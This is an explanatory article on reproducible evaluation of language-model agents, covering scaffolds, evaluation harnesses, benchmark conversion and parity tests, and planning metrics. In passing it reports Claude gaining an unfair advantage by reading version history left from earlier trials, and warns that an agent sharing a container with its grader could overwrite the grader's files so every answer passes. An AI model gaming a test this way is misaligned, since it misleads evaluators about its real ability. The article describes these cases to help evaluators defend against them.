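# Reproducible evaluation of language-model agents: harnesses, metrics and the comparison of models

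## What is being measured when an agent is tested

A language-model agent is a computer program in which a large language model pursues a goal by choosing actions, such as typing commands into a terminal, clicking through a website, editing files or playing a game. Developers, buyers and government institutes test agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for marking each one, and usually report the result as a success rate. This practice grew out of simpler tests in which a model answers a question and a program compares the answer with a key. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Question Answering to Task Completion* that an agent, unlike a single call to a model, works in a closed loop in which it acts on something outside itself, receives the results and uses them to choose its next action.

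An agent's actions change the rest of its test, which changes what its score measures. If it deletes a file with its third command, the file is still missing at the fortieth. By contrast, the twelfth question on a question-and-answer test stays the same whatever the model answered to the eleventh. Static questions can test some of what an agent needs, such as following instructions or knowing which tool suits a job. But Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* that these questions do not measure how an agent's actions change what it observes later.

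Mistakes also compound. Suppose a task takes 50 steps and a single bad step makes it fail. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes about 61% of such tasks, and an agent at 98% finishes about 36%, so a gap of one percentage point per step becomes a gap of roughly 24 points per task. Real agents recover from many errors, so this calculation underestimates their success, but small differences that are not errors can also compound. Two programs running the same model can produce slightly different text from identical input. Zhu and colleagues note that in an agent, such a difference can change the next command, then the next observation, and so the rest of the attempt.

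An agent's result also depends on the computer it runs on. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes a task that requires fitting a Bayesian network. Some models begin by installing a large set of Python packages, which works if the machine has plenty of memory. If it has little, it runs out during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and don't reach the limit, so which approach succeeds depends on the amount of memory.

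### The parts of an agent test

A language model only produces text, so separate software, called the scaffold, has to carry out the commands in that text and feed the results back to the model. *Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 923,158 evaluation records from 30 benchmarks, therefore defines an agent as one model in one scaffold. It covers 343 models and 221 scaffolds, which combine into 745 distinct agents. The research group Epoch AI likewise reports results on Terminal-Bench, a widely used benchmark of terminal tasks, for each pairing of model and scaffold. The other parts of a test also have names, but these vary between authors.

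| Term | Meaning | Other names in the literature |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The language model itself, at a stated version and reasoning-effort setting (how much it reasons before it answers) | backbone |
| Scaffold | The software that turns a model into an agent: system prompt, tools, memory and control loop | harness, agent harness, execution harness |
| Agent | One model in one scaffold | agent system |
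| Evaluation harness | The software that sets up the environment, runs the agent, applies limits, grades the result and stores the record | harness, evaluation framework |
| Environment | The system the agent acts on and receives observations from | sandbox, if isolated |
| Task | One problem in a benchmark: an instruction, a starting state and a grader | problem, test case, item |
| Trial | One attempt by one agent at one task | rollout, episode |
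| Run | One pass of an agent over a whole task set, one trial per task | testing run |
| Trajectory | The recorded sequence of actions and observations in one trial | transcript, trace |
| Grader | The code, model or person that decides whether a trial succeeded | verifier, evaluator, judge |
| Configuration | Everything fixed for a run: model, scaffold, prompt, settings, limits, environment version and grader version | set-up, protocol |

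Published work uses "harness" for two different things. An evaluation harness, such as the one for SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, wraps an agent to run it against tasks, while an agent harness, such as Anthropic's coding product Claude Code, wraps a model so that it can act. *Harness Engineering* (2026) spells out this contrast. *What makes a harness a harness* (Macedo, 2026) traces both senses to the test harness of ordinary software engineering, a set of scripts that runs code under controlled conditions. It distinguishes the two by when they operate, with the agent harness, or scaffold, acting during the task and the evaluation harness measuring afterwards. In practice the distinction is less clear, because an evaluation harness also enforces time and memory limits that can end an attempt partway through.

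Some authors also distinguish the "scaffold", which a developer assembles beforehand, from the "harness" that executes it. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) drops this distinction because the running program keeps rebuilding the prompts and tool lists, so assembly and execution overlap. A worse confusion arises when "harness" is used for both the software around the model and the software around the agent. Calling the first the "scaffold" and the second the "evaluation harness" at least avoids that. Readers who see a change in score attributed to "the harness" have to find out which of the two the experimenters changed.

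### One trial from start to finish

In an invented example, a folder on a Linux machine holds 31 days of login records, seven of them in compressed files, and the agent has to count the failed logins on each day. Real terminal tasks are built in much the same way. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes a Terminal-Bench task as consisting of a written instruction, a container, a set of tests and a reference solution.

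The evaluation harness begins by starting the container, an isolated environment with its own files and programs. Anything left over from earlier trials matters, because if the finished table from the last attempt is still in the folder, the agent can copy it. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports a similar case, in which Claude gained an unfair advantage on some internal tasks by examining the version history left by previous trials.

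Next the agent receives its instruction, to count the failed logins for each day and save the result as a table. The result of the trial can depend on whether the instruction gives the table's file name and folder. If it doesn't, an agent that saves the table in the home folder fails if the grader checks only a different one. According to Anthropic, an audit of Terminal-Bench found tests that assumed a file location the instruction never gave.

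The scaffold first assembles the context, which is all the text sent to the model, from its standing instructions, the tool descriptions and the task. The model returns a command that lists the folder. The scaffold runs it in the container and adds the output to the context. The model then returns a command that searches the files, and this loop of action and observation continues. How the scaffold handles long output can change the score. Suppose it cuts every output after 24 lines, and the seven compressed files come last in the listing. The model never receives their names, counts 24 days instead of 31, and produces a tidy but wrong table. With a cut at 40 lines, the same model might well have produced a correct one.

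The loop ends when the agent submits its work, or when the evaluation harness stops it at a limit on time, steps or tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write). Different evaluators choose different limits. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) allowed five hours per trial on version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench set a flat eight hours for version 4.0, and the leading models then rarely or never ran out of time. Counting logins takes minutes, so neither limit would affect the result. A sixty-second limit would, and it would especially affect an agent that went back to check its totals.

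Then the grader inspects the final state of the container. The agent's closing message does not affect this kind of check. In Anthropic's example, an agent says it has booked a flight, and the grader checks whether the reservation exists in the database. For the login task, the grader opens the table and compares 31 counts with the correct ones. Someone has to decide how exact the match must be, such as whether "1 March" is acceptable when the answer key has "2026-03-01". Anthropic found a grader on one benchmark that penalised 96.12 because it did not match 96.124991…. If a task has several checks, the benchmark also needs a rule for combining them. On a benchmark of legal work, Krsteski and colleagues found that agents passed every check in only 0.17% of trials, although the average trial passed 29% of its checks. The ranking of the five agents was almost the same under both measures.

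Finally, the evaluation harness stores the trajectory together with the configuration, and the level of detail it records can affect the score. Zhu and colleagues warn that if the model provider's content filter blocks a request, a log that holds only "pass" or "fail" makes this look like a failure of the agent. With a fuller log, evaluators can find such trials and decide whether to count, exclude or repeat them.

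### The loop in one line of notation

Researchers often describe this loop as a partially observable Markov decision process. In words: the environment is always in some state, the agent takes an action, the state changes, perhaps with an element of chance, and the agent receives an observation that reveals only part of the new state. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the present state and the action, whatever path led there. "Partially observable" fits the login task well, since the compressed files were in the container whether or not their names reached the model. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a comparison of scaffolds on medical tasks, writes one step of the loop as follows, in slightly simplified form:

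$$c_t = C(s_t), \qquad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid c_t), \qquad (o_t, s_{t+1}) \sim U(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t)$$

The state $s_t$ at step $t$ includes everything, such as the files, the history so far and the remaining budget. The function $C$ builds the context $c_t$ from this state. The model $\pi$ draws an action $a_t$ based only on that context, and $U$ executes the action and returns an observation $o_t$ and the next state. The loop repeats until a stopping rule applies, and the grader then scores the trajectory between 0 and 1.

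The model appears only in the middle term. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the model therefore has access only to the part of the state that the scaffold passes on, and has no memory between steps beyond what the scaffold puts back into the context. The paper concludes that error recovery and coherence over long tasks are properties of the scaffold and not of the model, which seems too strong. Two models can receive the same shortened file listing, and one may request the remaining lines while the other carries on, a difference that lies in $\pi$.

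### Which question a score answers

Zhu and colleagues imagine two models that score 62 and 58 on the same benchmark. The meaning of the four-point difference depends on how the testers set up the comparison.

A company choosing an agent to deploy needs a comparison of finished products. Each product has its own model, scaffold and prompts, and the testers equalise only external conditions, such as the tasks, the grader and the budget. The comparison shows which product did better but not which component made the difference, though that may not matter to the buyer.

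Finding out which model is stronger requires testing both in the same scaffold under the same limits. Zhang and colleagues object that a benchmark score, as developers and researchers now report it, is well defined only as a property of the whole agent. Zhu and colleagues defend the narrower claim that one model outperformed the other under a declared configuration, and this claim holds up. The configuration matters because a shared scaffold may favor one model. If its developers built it around one of the two models, the test partly measures how well the other fits the scaffold.

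What a model can do at its best is a separate question, and it matters most to people who assess risks, such as whether a model could help with a cyberattack. Giving every model the same prompts and settings can hide this ability, because they may suit some models badly. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the term "capability elicitation" for the search for suitable prompts and settings. It was issued by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. Agent tests are formally outside the guidance's scope, but it says that many of its practices apply to them.

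Elicitation can lead testers to overestimate or underestimate a model's ability. Testers who tune their prompts on the tasks they report tend to overstate the ability, so the guidance is to keep a separate set of tasks for the final score. Even after long tuning, a low score doesn't rule out that someone else would find a better way to use the model.

### Repeating, reproducing and generalising

People who rely on a score want to know whether repeating the test would produce the same result. A test can be repeated in several ways. The least demanding is a rerun, in which the same team runs the same configuration again without deliberately changing anything, and even then results vary. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, setting the temperature (the control for randomness in a model's output) to zero does not eliminate this variation,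 because other effects remain, such as how the provider groups requests into batches.

Reproduction also requires that another team, using other machines, get the same result from the published description. Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 on its own computer cluster and got scores that did not match the official leaderboard. The benchmark specified an amount of memory for each task but not how to enforce it. Anthropic's cluster killed a container as soon as it exceeded that amount, while the leaderboard's provider tolerated brief overshoots.

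Different teams can agree on a result that is wrong. For example, a grader that checks the wrong folder will reject the same correct table on every rerun and every machine.

Generalisation concerns tasks that are not in the benchmark. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions, from generalised accuracy, which is performance across the wider population of similar questions. Generalised accuracy is more uncertain because its estimate also depends on which questions happened to be included. Two models may therefore differ significantly on the benchmark while the evidence for a difference in the wider population remains inconclusive. NIST worked with question-and-answer tests, but the same reasoning applies to agents, whose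 task sets are often small. Terminal-Bench 2.0, for example, has 89 tasks. Rerunning an agent a thousand times would measure its success rate on those tasks very precisely, but would not reduce the uncertainty that comes from how the tasks were selected. Nor would it show whether the tasks resemble the work a buyer has in mind, which evaluators call external validity.

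## How reproducible harnesses are built and checked

Two teams can test the same agent on the same benchmark and get different scores because one of them installed a newer package, allowed more time or repeated the trials that crashed. A reproducible evaluation harness fixes these choices in advance and records them.

| Component | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| Versioned tasks | Teams use different wordings, answer keys or subsets under one benchmark name |
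| Pinned environment image | Software packages change or disappear between runs |
| Reset to a clean state | Files or database entries left by one trial affect the next |
| Fixed interface between agent and environment | Agents get different tools, or the same information in different forms |
| Limits on steps, tokens and time | One agent gets more chances to finish than another |
| Versioned grader | The same work passes under one version of the grading code and fails under another |
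| Repeated trials | A lucky run looks like typical performance |
| Rule for infrastructure errors | One team counts a crashed machine as a failure, and another repeats the trial |
| Cost accounting | Two agents look equal although one spent far more |
| Full logs | Nobody can find out afterwards why two results differ |

### What goes wrong without them

The developers of Harbor, an evaluation harness that grew out of Terminal-Bench, have converted more than 80 existing benchmarks to a common format. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that on several benchmarks the published reference solutions failed the benchmark's own tests. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of 731 software repairs, 15 reference solutions were invalid and another nine timed out. Across benchmarks, usually the solution was sound but the environment had changed since release. A pinned image,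 which stores exact versions of the operating system and packages, prevents most of this drift, but it doesn't prevent failures that depend on the date. For example, the result of one task in the multilingual version of SWE-bench depends on the year in which it runs.

Resetting the environment is easy when every task has its own container, because the harness can delete the container and start another. In WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks, all the tasks share working copies of sites such as GitLab and Reddit, so a comment that an agent posts during one task is still there in the next unless something removes it. *CUBE* (Lacoste, Gontier and colleagues, 2026) notes that WebArena recommends running its tasks one after another for this kind of reason. OSWorld, which tests agents on a full desktop computer, restores a saved snapshot for each task and needs more than 20 GB of memory per agent.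 If a benchmark randomizes its starting state, for example by shuffling a website's layout, the harness also has to store the random seed.

The model is harder to keep fixed than the environment, because it usually runs on someone else's computers. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) found in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* that some providers replaced a model's weights without notice under the same name. OpenRouter, which passes requests to many providers, could serve differently compressed versions of a model under a single name. Evaluators can't prevent this, but Harbor's developers record the exact model identifier they requested and the dates of the run, so that a later reader can at least suspect a change.

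Settings with the same name can also differ. In the tests by Kapoor and colleagues, "high" reasoning effort for Anthropic's models meant a budget of 4,096 tokens, which was the default in LiteLLM, the library they used to send requests to different providers. OpenAI does not publish the budget for its "high" setting. A log that records only the word "high" therefore doesn't give another team enough information to reproduce the setting.

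An agent can't plan for a deadline it doesn't know, so limits are a matter of fairness as well as consistency. In Harbor-Index, a selection of 82 difficult tasks from the converted benchmarks, each task's instructions list the time, processor, memory and storage limits that the harness enforces. Its developers typically set the time limit at 1.2 times what the fastest leading model had needed, which makes speed a large part of the score. Of the 1,476 trials that Shi and colleagues ran on these tasks, 453 timed out without an answer.

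Graders change too. The developers of Harbor made eleven corrections to the grading script of DA-Code, a data-science benchmark, before the benchmark's own reference answers passed. On GSO, where agents have to make programs run faster, 13 of the 102 reference solutions failed validation because their measured speed varied between runs. Keeping the same grader version prevents corrections from changing scores between evaluations, but it doesn't stop measured speed from varying. Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* lists one agent at 77.8% on CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing scientific results, and at 95.5% after people corrected the grading by hand. Because corrections can change a score this much, the grader's version should be reported with it.

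The grader also needs protection from the agent. If both run in the same container, an agent can overwrite the files the grader depends on, so that every answer passes. Running the reference solution doesn't reveal this weakness, because it doesn't change those files. Shi and colleagues now look for such weaknesses before accepting a converted benchmark. One remedy is to run the grader in a separate environment.

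Evaluators need a rule for when to repeat a crashed trial, and the rule shouldn't depend on the score. If an agent succeeds half the time and evaluators repeat every failed trial once, its measured success rate rises to 75%, although the agent is no better. Harbor's developers repeat a trial if the recorded error came from the infrastructure, such as a provider outage, a container that failed to start or a malformed reply from the model acting as grader. They don't repeat it if the agent runs out of time, fills up its context or refuses the task. In ambiguous cases, they read the trajectory and write down their decision.

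A harness should store token counts as well as dollars so that costs can be recalculated when prices change. Prices also vary widely between models. In September 2025, a million input tokens cost $15 for Claude Opus 4.1 and $0.10 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Kapoor and colleagues found that GPT-5 and o4-mini each scored 30% on ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis tasks, so a leaderboard that listed only success rates would rank them equally even though GPT-5 cost about five times as much.

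### Three working systems

Inspect is an open-source Python framework that the UK AI Security Institute released in 2024. An Inspect task combines a dataset, a solver and a scorer. Each sample in the dataset holds an input and usually a target, such as the correct answer. The solver can be anything from a single model call to a full agent with tools. It attempts each sample, and the scorer grades the attempt. If the agent needs to run commands, Inspect starts a separate sandbox for each sample, usually a Docker container.

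In Inspect, an epoch is one repetition of the samples. With five epochs, every sample gets five trials, and a rule called a reducer combines the five results into one. The default reducer takes the average, but another counts the sample as solved if any trial succeeded, which can produce a much higher score from the same trials. Evaluators can limit the number of messages, the tokens and the elapsed time. They can also limit working time, which excludes time spent waiting for a busy provider, so that a crowded server doesn't use up the agent's allowance.

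Inspect logs the settings, package versions, model calls and scores for every evaluation. Evaluators can apply a new scorer to an old log without rerunning the agent, which separates the effect of a grading change from chance variation in the agent. This works only if the log holds everything the scorer needs, which rules out a grader that has to open files in a container that no longer exists.

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), built by a team at Princeton University, spreads a benchmark's tasks over hundreds of virtual machines on Microsoft's Azure cloud. This lets it finish in hours an evaluation that could take weeks if the tasks ran one at a time. HAL sets up each machine, assigns work to it and shuts it down. Developers can use the same interface on their own computer or in Docker while debugging.

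HAL requires only that the developer of a scaffold provide one Python function that accepts a task's input and returns the agent's responses, so existing scaffolds are easy to connect. HAL runs them separately from the benchmark's own software so that their packages don't conflict. Its logging tool records each model call with its token count and cost. Kapoor and colleagues still had to repair individual scaffolds because providers changed their interfaces. Several stopped working when OpenAI removed one argument from requests to its o3 and o4-mini models. A harness that treats such a crash as a wrong answer will underestimate the model's performance.

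Kapoor and colleagues tested HAL with 21,730 trials across nine models and nine benchmarks, for about $40,000, or just under $2 per trial. In the logs, they also found that benchmark data had leaked into one scaffold, and they discarded its results. The most recent count on HAL's website is 26,597 trials. Princeton University has paused adding new models while the team works on measuring reliability, so the leaderboard no longer shows how current models compare. The logs are still available, but encrypted so that web scrapers can't collect the benchmark answers in them.

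Harbor uses a common format for tasks. Each task has an instruction, an environment, tests and a solution, as in Terminal-Bench. An adapter converts an existing benchmark into this format, and separate code connects each agent's scaffold to Harbor. Connecting $m$ benchmarks to $n$ agents can take $m \times n$ integrations without a common format, but takes $m + n$ with one. In May 2026 Harbor supported 22 agents and more than 80 benchmarks. For 22 agents and exactly 80 benchmarks, the common format requires 102 integrations instead of 1,760.

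The saving depends on the adapters being correct, so Harbor's developers check them. The reference solution should pass every test, and the adapter's documentation has to explain any exception. An automated reviewer and then human reviewers examine the code, and a team leader gives final approval. In a large evaluation, the developers try every combination of model and scaffold on 1% of a benchmark's tasks, then on 10%, before running the rest. They used this procedure in a study that cost more than $300,000 and covered 54 benchmarks and 6,627 tasks, with three trials for each of 16 combinations of model and scaffold.

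Every trial record in that study includes the scaffold's version, the full configuration, any error, and a checksum of the task, which changes if anyone edits the task files. The public release holds 793,698 trials and takes up about 340 GB. This is more trials than the study used, because the release includes some that the developers later repeated, so anyone recalculating the published scores has to know which trials counted.

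### Testing whether a converted benchmark is still the same test

Even a careful conversion can change the score. The wording of the prompt, the basic software in the container or the default settings of the model may all differ slightly. Shi and colleagues therefore run parity experiments, in which the same agent attempts both the original benchmark and the Harbor version, with matching prompts, tools and settings. By default they make three runs on each side. They report the mean and its standard error, which is the standard deviation $s$ of the run scores divided by the square root of the number of runs:

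$$s_{\bar{x}} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{k}}$$

An adapter passes if the two means agree "within a margin consistent with their standard errors". If they don't, the developers look for the fault and repeat the experiment.

The developers match the agents in different ways depending on the original benchmark. Some benchmarks already use an agent that Harbor supports. Others come with their own agent, which the developers port to Harbor. Many older benchmarks have no agent because they required only an answer from a model. For these, the developers copy the original benchmark, add an agent to the copy and compare it with the Harbor version. They allow small changes to the prompt or output format as long as both versions get them.

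Of the 58 benchmarks with published percentage scores on both sides, 55 have means that differ by two points or less. The quality of the evidence varies.

| Benchmark | Agent | Runs per side | Tasks used | Original (%) | Harbor (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | mini-swe-agent with GPT-5 mini | 3 | 499 of 500 | 56.3 ± 0.0 | 54.5 ± 0.7 |
| SWE-Lancer (freelance software jobs) | Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 | 5 | 463 of 463 | 48.4 ± 1.0 | 47.6 ± 0.4 |
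| USACO (programming contests) | Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | 304 of 304 | 40.3 ± 0.4 | 43.0 ± 1.4 |
| FrontierCS (open-ended algorithms) | Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 10 of 172 | 68.9 ± 11.5 | 53.4 ± 9.9 |
| GAIA2 (simulated apps) | The benchmark's own agent with GPT-5 mini | 2 | 100 of 800 | 6.0 ± 1.0 | 6.0 ± 0.0 |
| SWE-smith (synthetic software repairs) | mini-swe-agent with Claude 3 Haiku | Not stated | 100 of 100 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

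The SWE-Lancer results are good evidence that the benchmark was converted correctly. The experiment included every task, and the agent solved nearly half of them. Five runs each of the original and converted versions produced mean scores less than a point apart. A conversion fault that broke a tenth of the tasks the agent could solve would probably have produced a larger gap.

At the other extreme, the means for FrontierCS differ by 15.5 points, but this is only about one standard error because the experiment used ten tasks and the scores varied widely. The rule becomes easier to satisfy as the measurements get noisier. A stricter test would set the largest acceptable difference beforehand, say two points, and pass the adapter only if the data ruled out a larger one.

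The perfect match on SWE-smith is even weaker evidence, because the agent solved no tasks with the adapter or without it. An adapter that made every task impossible would have produced the same result. A parity experiment needs an agent that can solve a reasonable share of the tasks.

Some agreements also rest on indirect comparisons. For Aider Polyglot, a set of programming exercises, the developers compared the original with an earlier Terminal-Bench adapter, and then that adapter with Harbor. If each comparison could miss a two-point difference, the two together could miss a four-point difference. The original SWT-Bench, in which agents write tests that expose a bug, has no script for running an agent, so the developers sent the same finished work to both graders. The identical scores of 20.55% show that the graders agree, but not that an agent would behave the same way in both environments.

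Even a precise match in a parity test is evidence only for the agent used in that test. ResearchCodeBench, which tests whether models can write code described in research papers, passed with scores of 41.0% and 40.7% using OpenAI's Codex scaffold. In the later large study, all five GPT and Gemini models scored below 1% on it in Terminus-2, a simple terminal scaffold that Harbor's developers used with every model. The same five models scored between 42% and 87% in Codex or Google's Gemini CLI. Some incompatibility between Terminus-2 and the converted benchmark, which a parity test with Codex could not have found, seems a more likely explanation for the low scores than an inability to write the code.

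Parity results for two other benchmarks also did not reveal serious faults. GAIA2 includes simulated events, such as a message that arrives while the agent is working. Human reviewers later examined four GAIA2 tasks and found that the Harbor version never triggered the event that the grader was waiting for. One agent spent 36 hours and 270 steps receiving empty notifications. The fault may have gone unnoticed because the parity experiment used GAIA2's own agent, while the reviewed trials used general-purpose agents, which connect through a different mode of the adapter. The low score of 6% would have made the fault hard to see in any case.

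MMAU tests the understanding of speech, music and other sounds. Its mean score was 56.6% on both the original and Harbor sides of the experiment. Yet Shi and colleagues found that the Harbor adapter discards the audio and gives the agent a written transcript, from which no agent can judge a speaker's tone of voice. MMAU had no agent of its own, so the original side used a modified copy of the benchmark. If the agent on that side also received only text, the two scores would agree without either measuring the understanding of audio.

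Parity also compares averages, so it can miss a fault that makes some tasks easier and others harder if the effects cancel out. Comparing results task by task would reveal more of these faults. No comparison with the original can reveal an error the original already contained, such as a wrong answer key, because an accurate conversion copies it. Testing for parity is still worthwhile because it can catch a conversion that shifts the score, but it can't replace checking the tasks themselves.

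### A common standard for benchmarks

Harbor's reduction from $m \times n$ to $m + n$ applies only within Harbor. If four other platforms have their own formats, someone has to convert every benchmark five times. Lacoste and colleagues call this repeated work the "integration tax". In March 2026 they counted more than 300 agent benchmarks and expected that number to double by year's end. Their proposal, CUBE (Common Unified Benchmark Environments), is a set of rules for packaging a benchmark once so that any platform can run it.

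CUBE has four layers. The task layer covers what an agent can observe and do, and how the harness resets and grades the task. The benchmark layer lists the tasks, starts them and manages anything they share, such as WebArena's websites. The package layer covers installation and the hardware required. The fourth layer is a public registry that describes each benchmark, including its licence and memory needs, so that researchers can find one they can run.

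The task layer combines two existing conventions, the Model Context Protocol and Gym. The Model Context Protocol lets an agent list the available tools and call them. Gym, an interface from reinforcement learning, provides commands to reset an environment, take a step and receive a score. In the traditional Gym loop, the agent waits for each action to finish. In the combined design, the agent can start a slow web search and do something else in the meantime, which some newer benchmarks require.

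CUBE can also test a benchmark without a language model. Every package must include a few sample tasks and a scripted agent that is certain to solve them, so a program can run the script after each change and confirm that it still gets full marks. Other tests check that resetting twice has the same effect as resetting once, that tasks running at the same time don't interfere with each other, and that the benchmark stays within its stated memory. These tests check directly for faults that a comparison of average scores might miss. However, they might not have caught the fault in GAIA2, because a scripted agent may take a different route from a real one, and GAIA2's reference solutions passed on all 800 tasks.

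When the standard was proposed, only nine benchmarks followed it, while Harbor had 46 adapters. Lacoste and colleagues argued that Harbor's one-container-per-task design left out benchmarks with shared infrastructure, such as WebArena and OSWorld. By the time Shi and colleagues published, Harbor had at least an approved adapter for OSWorld, though their list did not include WebArena.

Some researchers would rather let the platforms compete, or write converters between their formats. Lacoste and colleagues reply that competition would reward whichever platform has the largest catalogue, and that converters bring back the $m \times n$ problem. But converters cause that problem only if every format needs one to every other format. Converting everything to one central format avoids it, as Harbor does within its own system. A third option is to run a small set of good benchmarks instead of hundreds.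 This would save the most work, but developers would soon tune their agents to the chosen set.

A shared interface does not by itself make results comparable. CUBE lets researchers replace a benchmark's default tools, which is useful for studying the tools, but it means two teams can follow the standard and still give their agents different ways to use a browser. The configuration therefore has to list the tools as well as the model and the prompt.

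A standard also does not remove the risk that a shared scaffold favours some models, and results on Harbor-Index suggest that the risk is real. GPT-5.5 passed 28.0% of the tasks in Codex and 19.5% in Terminus-2, which has no built-in tools for images or web search. GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, passed 8.5% in Claude Code and 9.8% in Terminus-2, a difference of one task. GPT-5.5 therefore leads by 19.5 points when it runs in Codex and GLM 5.2 runs in Claude Code, but by 9.7 points when both run in Terminus-2. Each pass rate comes from a single run of 82 tasks, so the exact size of the change in the lead is uncertain.

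Harbor's developers test each model twice, once in Terminus-2, which all the models share, and once in a scaffold built by a model developer. This doubles the number of trials, but it shows when a ranking depends on the shared scaffold. The second scaffold isn't always built for the model being tested, though. On Harbor-Index, six models from developers other than Anthropic, including GLM 5.2, were tested in Claude Code, which Anthropic built for Claude.

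## Testing plans against a formal model of the environment

A harness can run a task identically every time and still record only whether each trial passed or failed. When an agent has to plan, or find a sequence of actions that leads to a goal, that result leaves out much of what happened. The agent may have reached the goal by a forbidden step, failed through one slip near the end, failed without ever getting close, or not noticed that the goal was impossible. Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, object that success rates do not distinguish these cases. They tested language models against a formal model of each environment, a set of explicit rules that a program can use to check whether each action was allowed.

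### What counts as a plan

The definitions come from automated planning, a field much older than language models. A planning task has five parts:

$$\Pi = \langle S, A, \gamma, s_0, G \rangle$$

$S$ is the set of possible states, $A$ the set of actions, $s_0$ the starting state and $G$ the set of states that satisfy the goal. The transition function $\gamma(s, a)$ is the state that results from taking action $a$ in state $s$. It is undefined for any combination of state and action that the rules forbid. For example, if nobody may switch off a busy server, $\gamma$ is undefined for that action in every state where the server is busy. An action is applicable in a state if $\gamma$ is defined for that combination.

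A plan $\pi = \langle a_1, \ldots, a_T \rangle$ is a list of actions with length $|\pi| = T$. It is executable if every action is applicable in the state that the earlier actions produced. It is valid if it is executable and ends in a goal state. A task is solvable if at least one valid plan exists, and $L^*$ is the length of the shortest one.

### How a validator checks each step

Researchers usually write planning tasks in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which lists the conditions and effects of every action. One task by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues has two servers, A and B, each with room for three "buckets" of web traffic. Bucket 1 is on server A, bucket 2 is on server B, and bucket 3 has no server yet. The goal is to have all three on A and to switch B off. The shortest plan has four actions: remove bucket 2 from B, assign it to A, assign bucket 3 to A, and switch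 off B.

VAL, a validation program from 2004, starts with a list of the facts that hold initially. It checks the first action's conditions against this list. If they hold, it deletes the facts that the action makes false and adds those that it makes true. Here, the first action reduces B's load from 1 to 0. VAL then repeats the process for each later action, using the updated list. Assigning the two buckets raises A's load to 2 and then to 3, which is within its capacity. Switching off B requires a load of 0, which B now has. After the last action, VAL compares the list with the goal and accepts the plan.

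Suppose the agent switches off B first. The validator stops at step 1 and reports that B's load is 1 where the rule requires 0. Researchers learn which step failed and why, which they might not be able to work out from the final state. The same plan also gets the same verdict every time, because the check doesn't use a language model.

The validator's result still depends on the parser that turns the model's text into formal actions, and on the task description. If the description leaves out a rule, the validator will reject a plan that breaks it, even if the plan was reasonable given what the model read.

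### Metrics for one plan

Suppose the shortest valid plan for a task has 10 actions and an agent finds a valid one with 14. Dividing the optimum by the plan's length gives a ratio of 0.71. The optimality gap measures the excess instead:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{|\pi| - C^*}{C^*} = \frac{14 - 10}{10} = 0.4$$

Here $C^*$ is the lowest cost of any valid plan, which equals $L^*$ when every action costs 1. Suppose the ninth action of the same plan breaks a rule, and that a violation ends the trial. For the other metrics, assume the task has four subgoals, the agent has met two of them by step 8, and it looks at the current state before actions 1, 5 and 12.

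| Metric | Definition | Valid plan of 14 actions | Same plan, illegal action at step 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Whether the plan is valid | 1 | 0 |
| Executability | Whether every action is applicable | 1 | 0 |
| Length ratio | Shortest length divided by plan length; 0 for a failure | 0.71 | 0 |
| Optimality gap | Excess cost divided by the lowest possible cost; valid plans only | 0.40 | No value |
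| Progress rate | Largest share of subgoals met so far | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Inspection rate | Share of actions before which the agent looked at the current state | 0.21 | 0.22 |

For a valid plan, the ratio and the gap contain the same information, since the gap is one divided by the ratio, minus one. But a failed plan counts as zero in an average of ratios and is left out of an average of gaps, so an agent that solves only the easiest tasks can have an average gap of zero. Anyone who reports an average gap therefore has to report the success rate too.

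Success weighted by path length (SPL), a metric from robot navigation, treats failures in the same way as the ratio. For $N$ tasks it is

$$\text{SPL} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i\,\frac{\ell_i}{\max(p_i, \ell_i)}$$

where $S_i$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, $\ell_i$ is the length of the shortest path and $p_i$ the length of the path that the robot took. With actions in place of metres, the 14-action plan again gets 0.71 and the illegal one 0.

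Progress rate gives credit for part of a task. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentBoard*, introduced it because most models of the time had success rates near zero in difficult environments, which made them look equally bad. For a task with $K$ subgoals, the progress rate at step $t$ is

$$r_t = \max_{0 \le i \le t} \; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f(s_i, g_k)$$

where $f(s_i, g_k)$ is 1 if state $s_i$ matches subgoal $g_k$ and 0 otherwise. In one household task, an agent has to put a clean egg in the microwave. The subgoals are to open the fridge, take the egg, clean it and put it in the microwave, so an agent that has only opened the fridge gets 0.25. Because of the maximum, it keeps this credit even if it later undoes its work.

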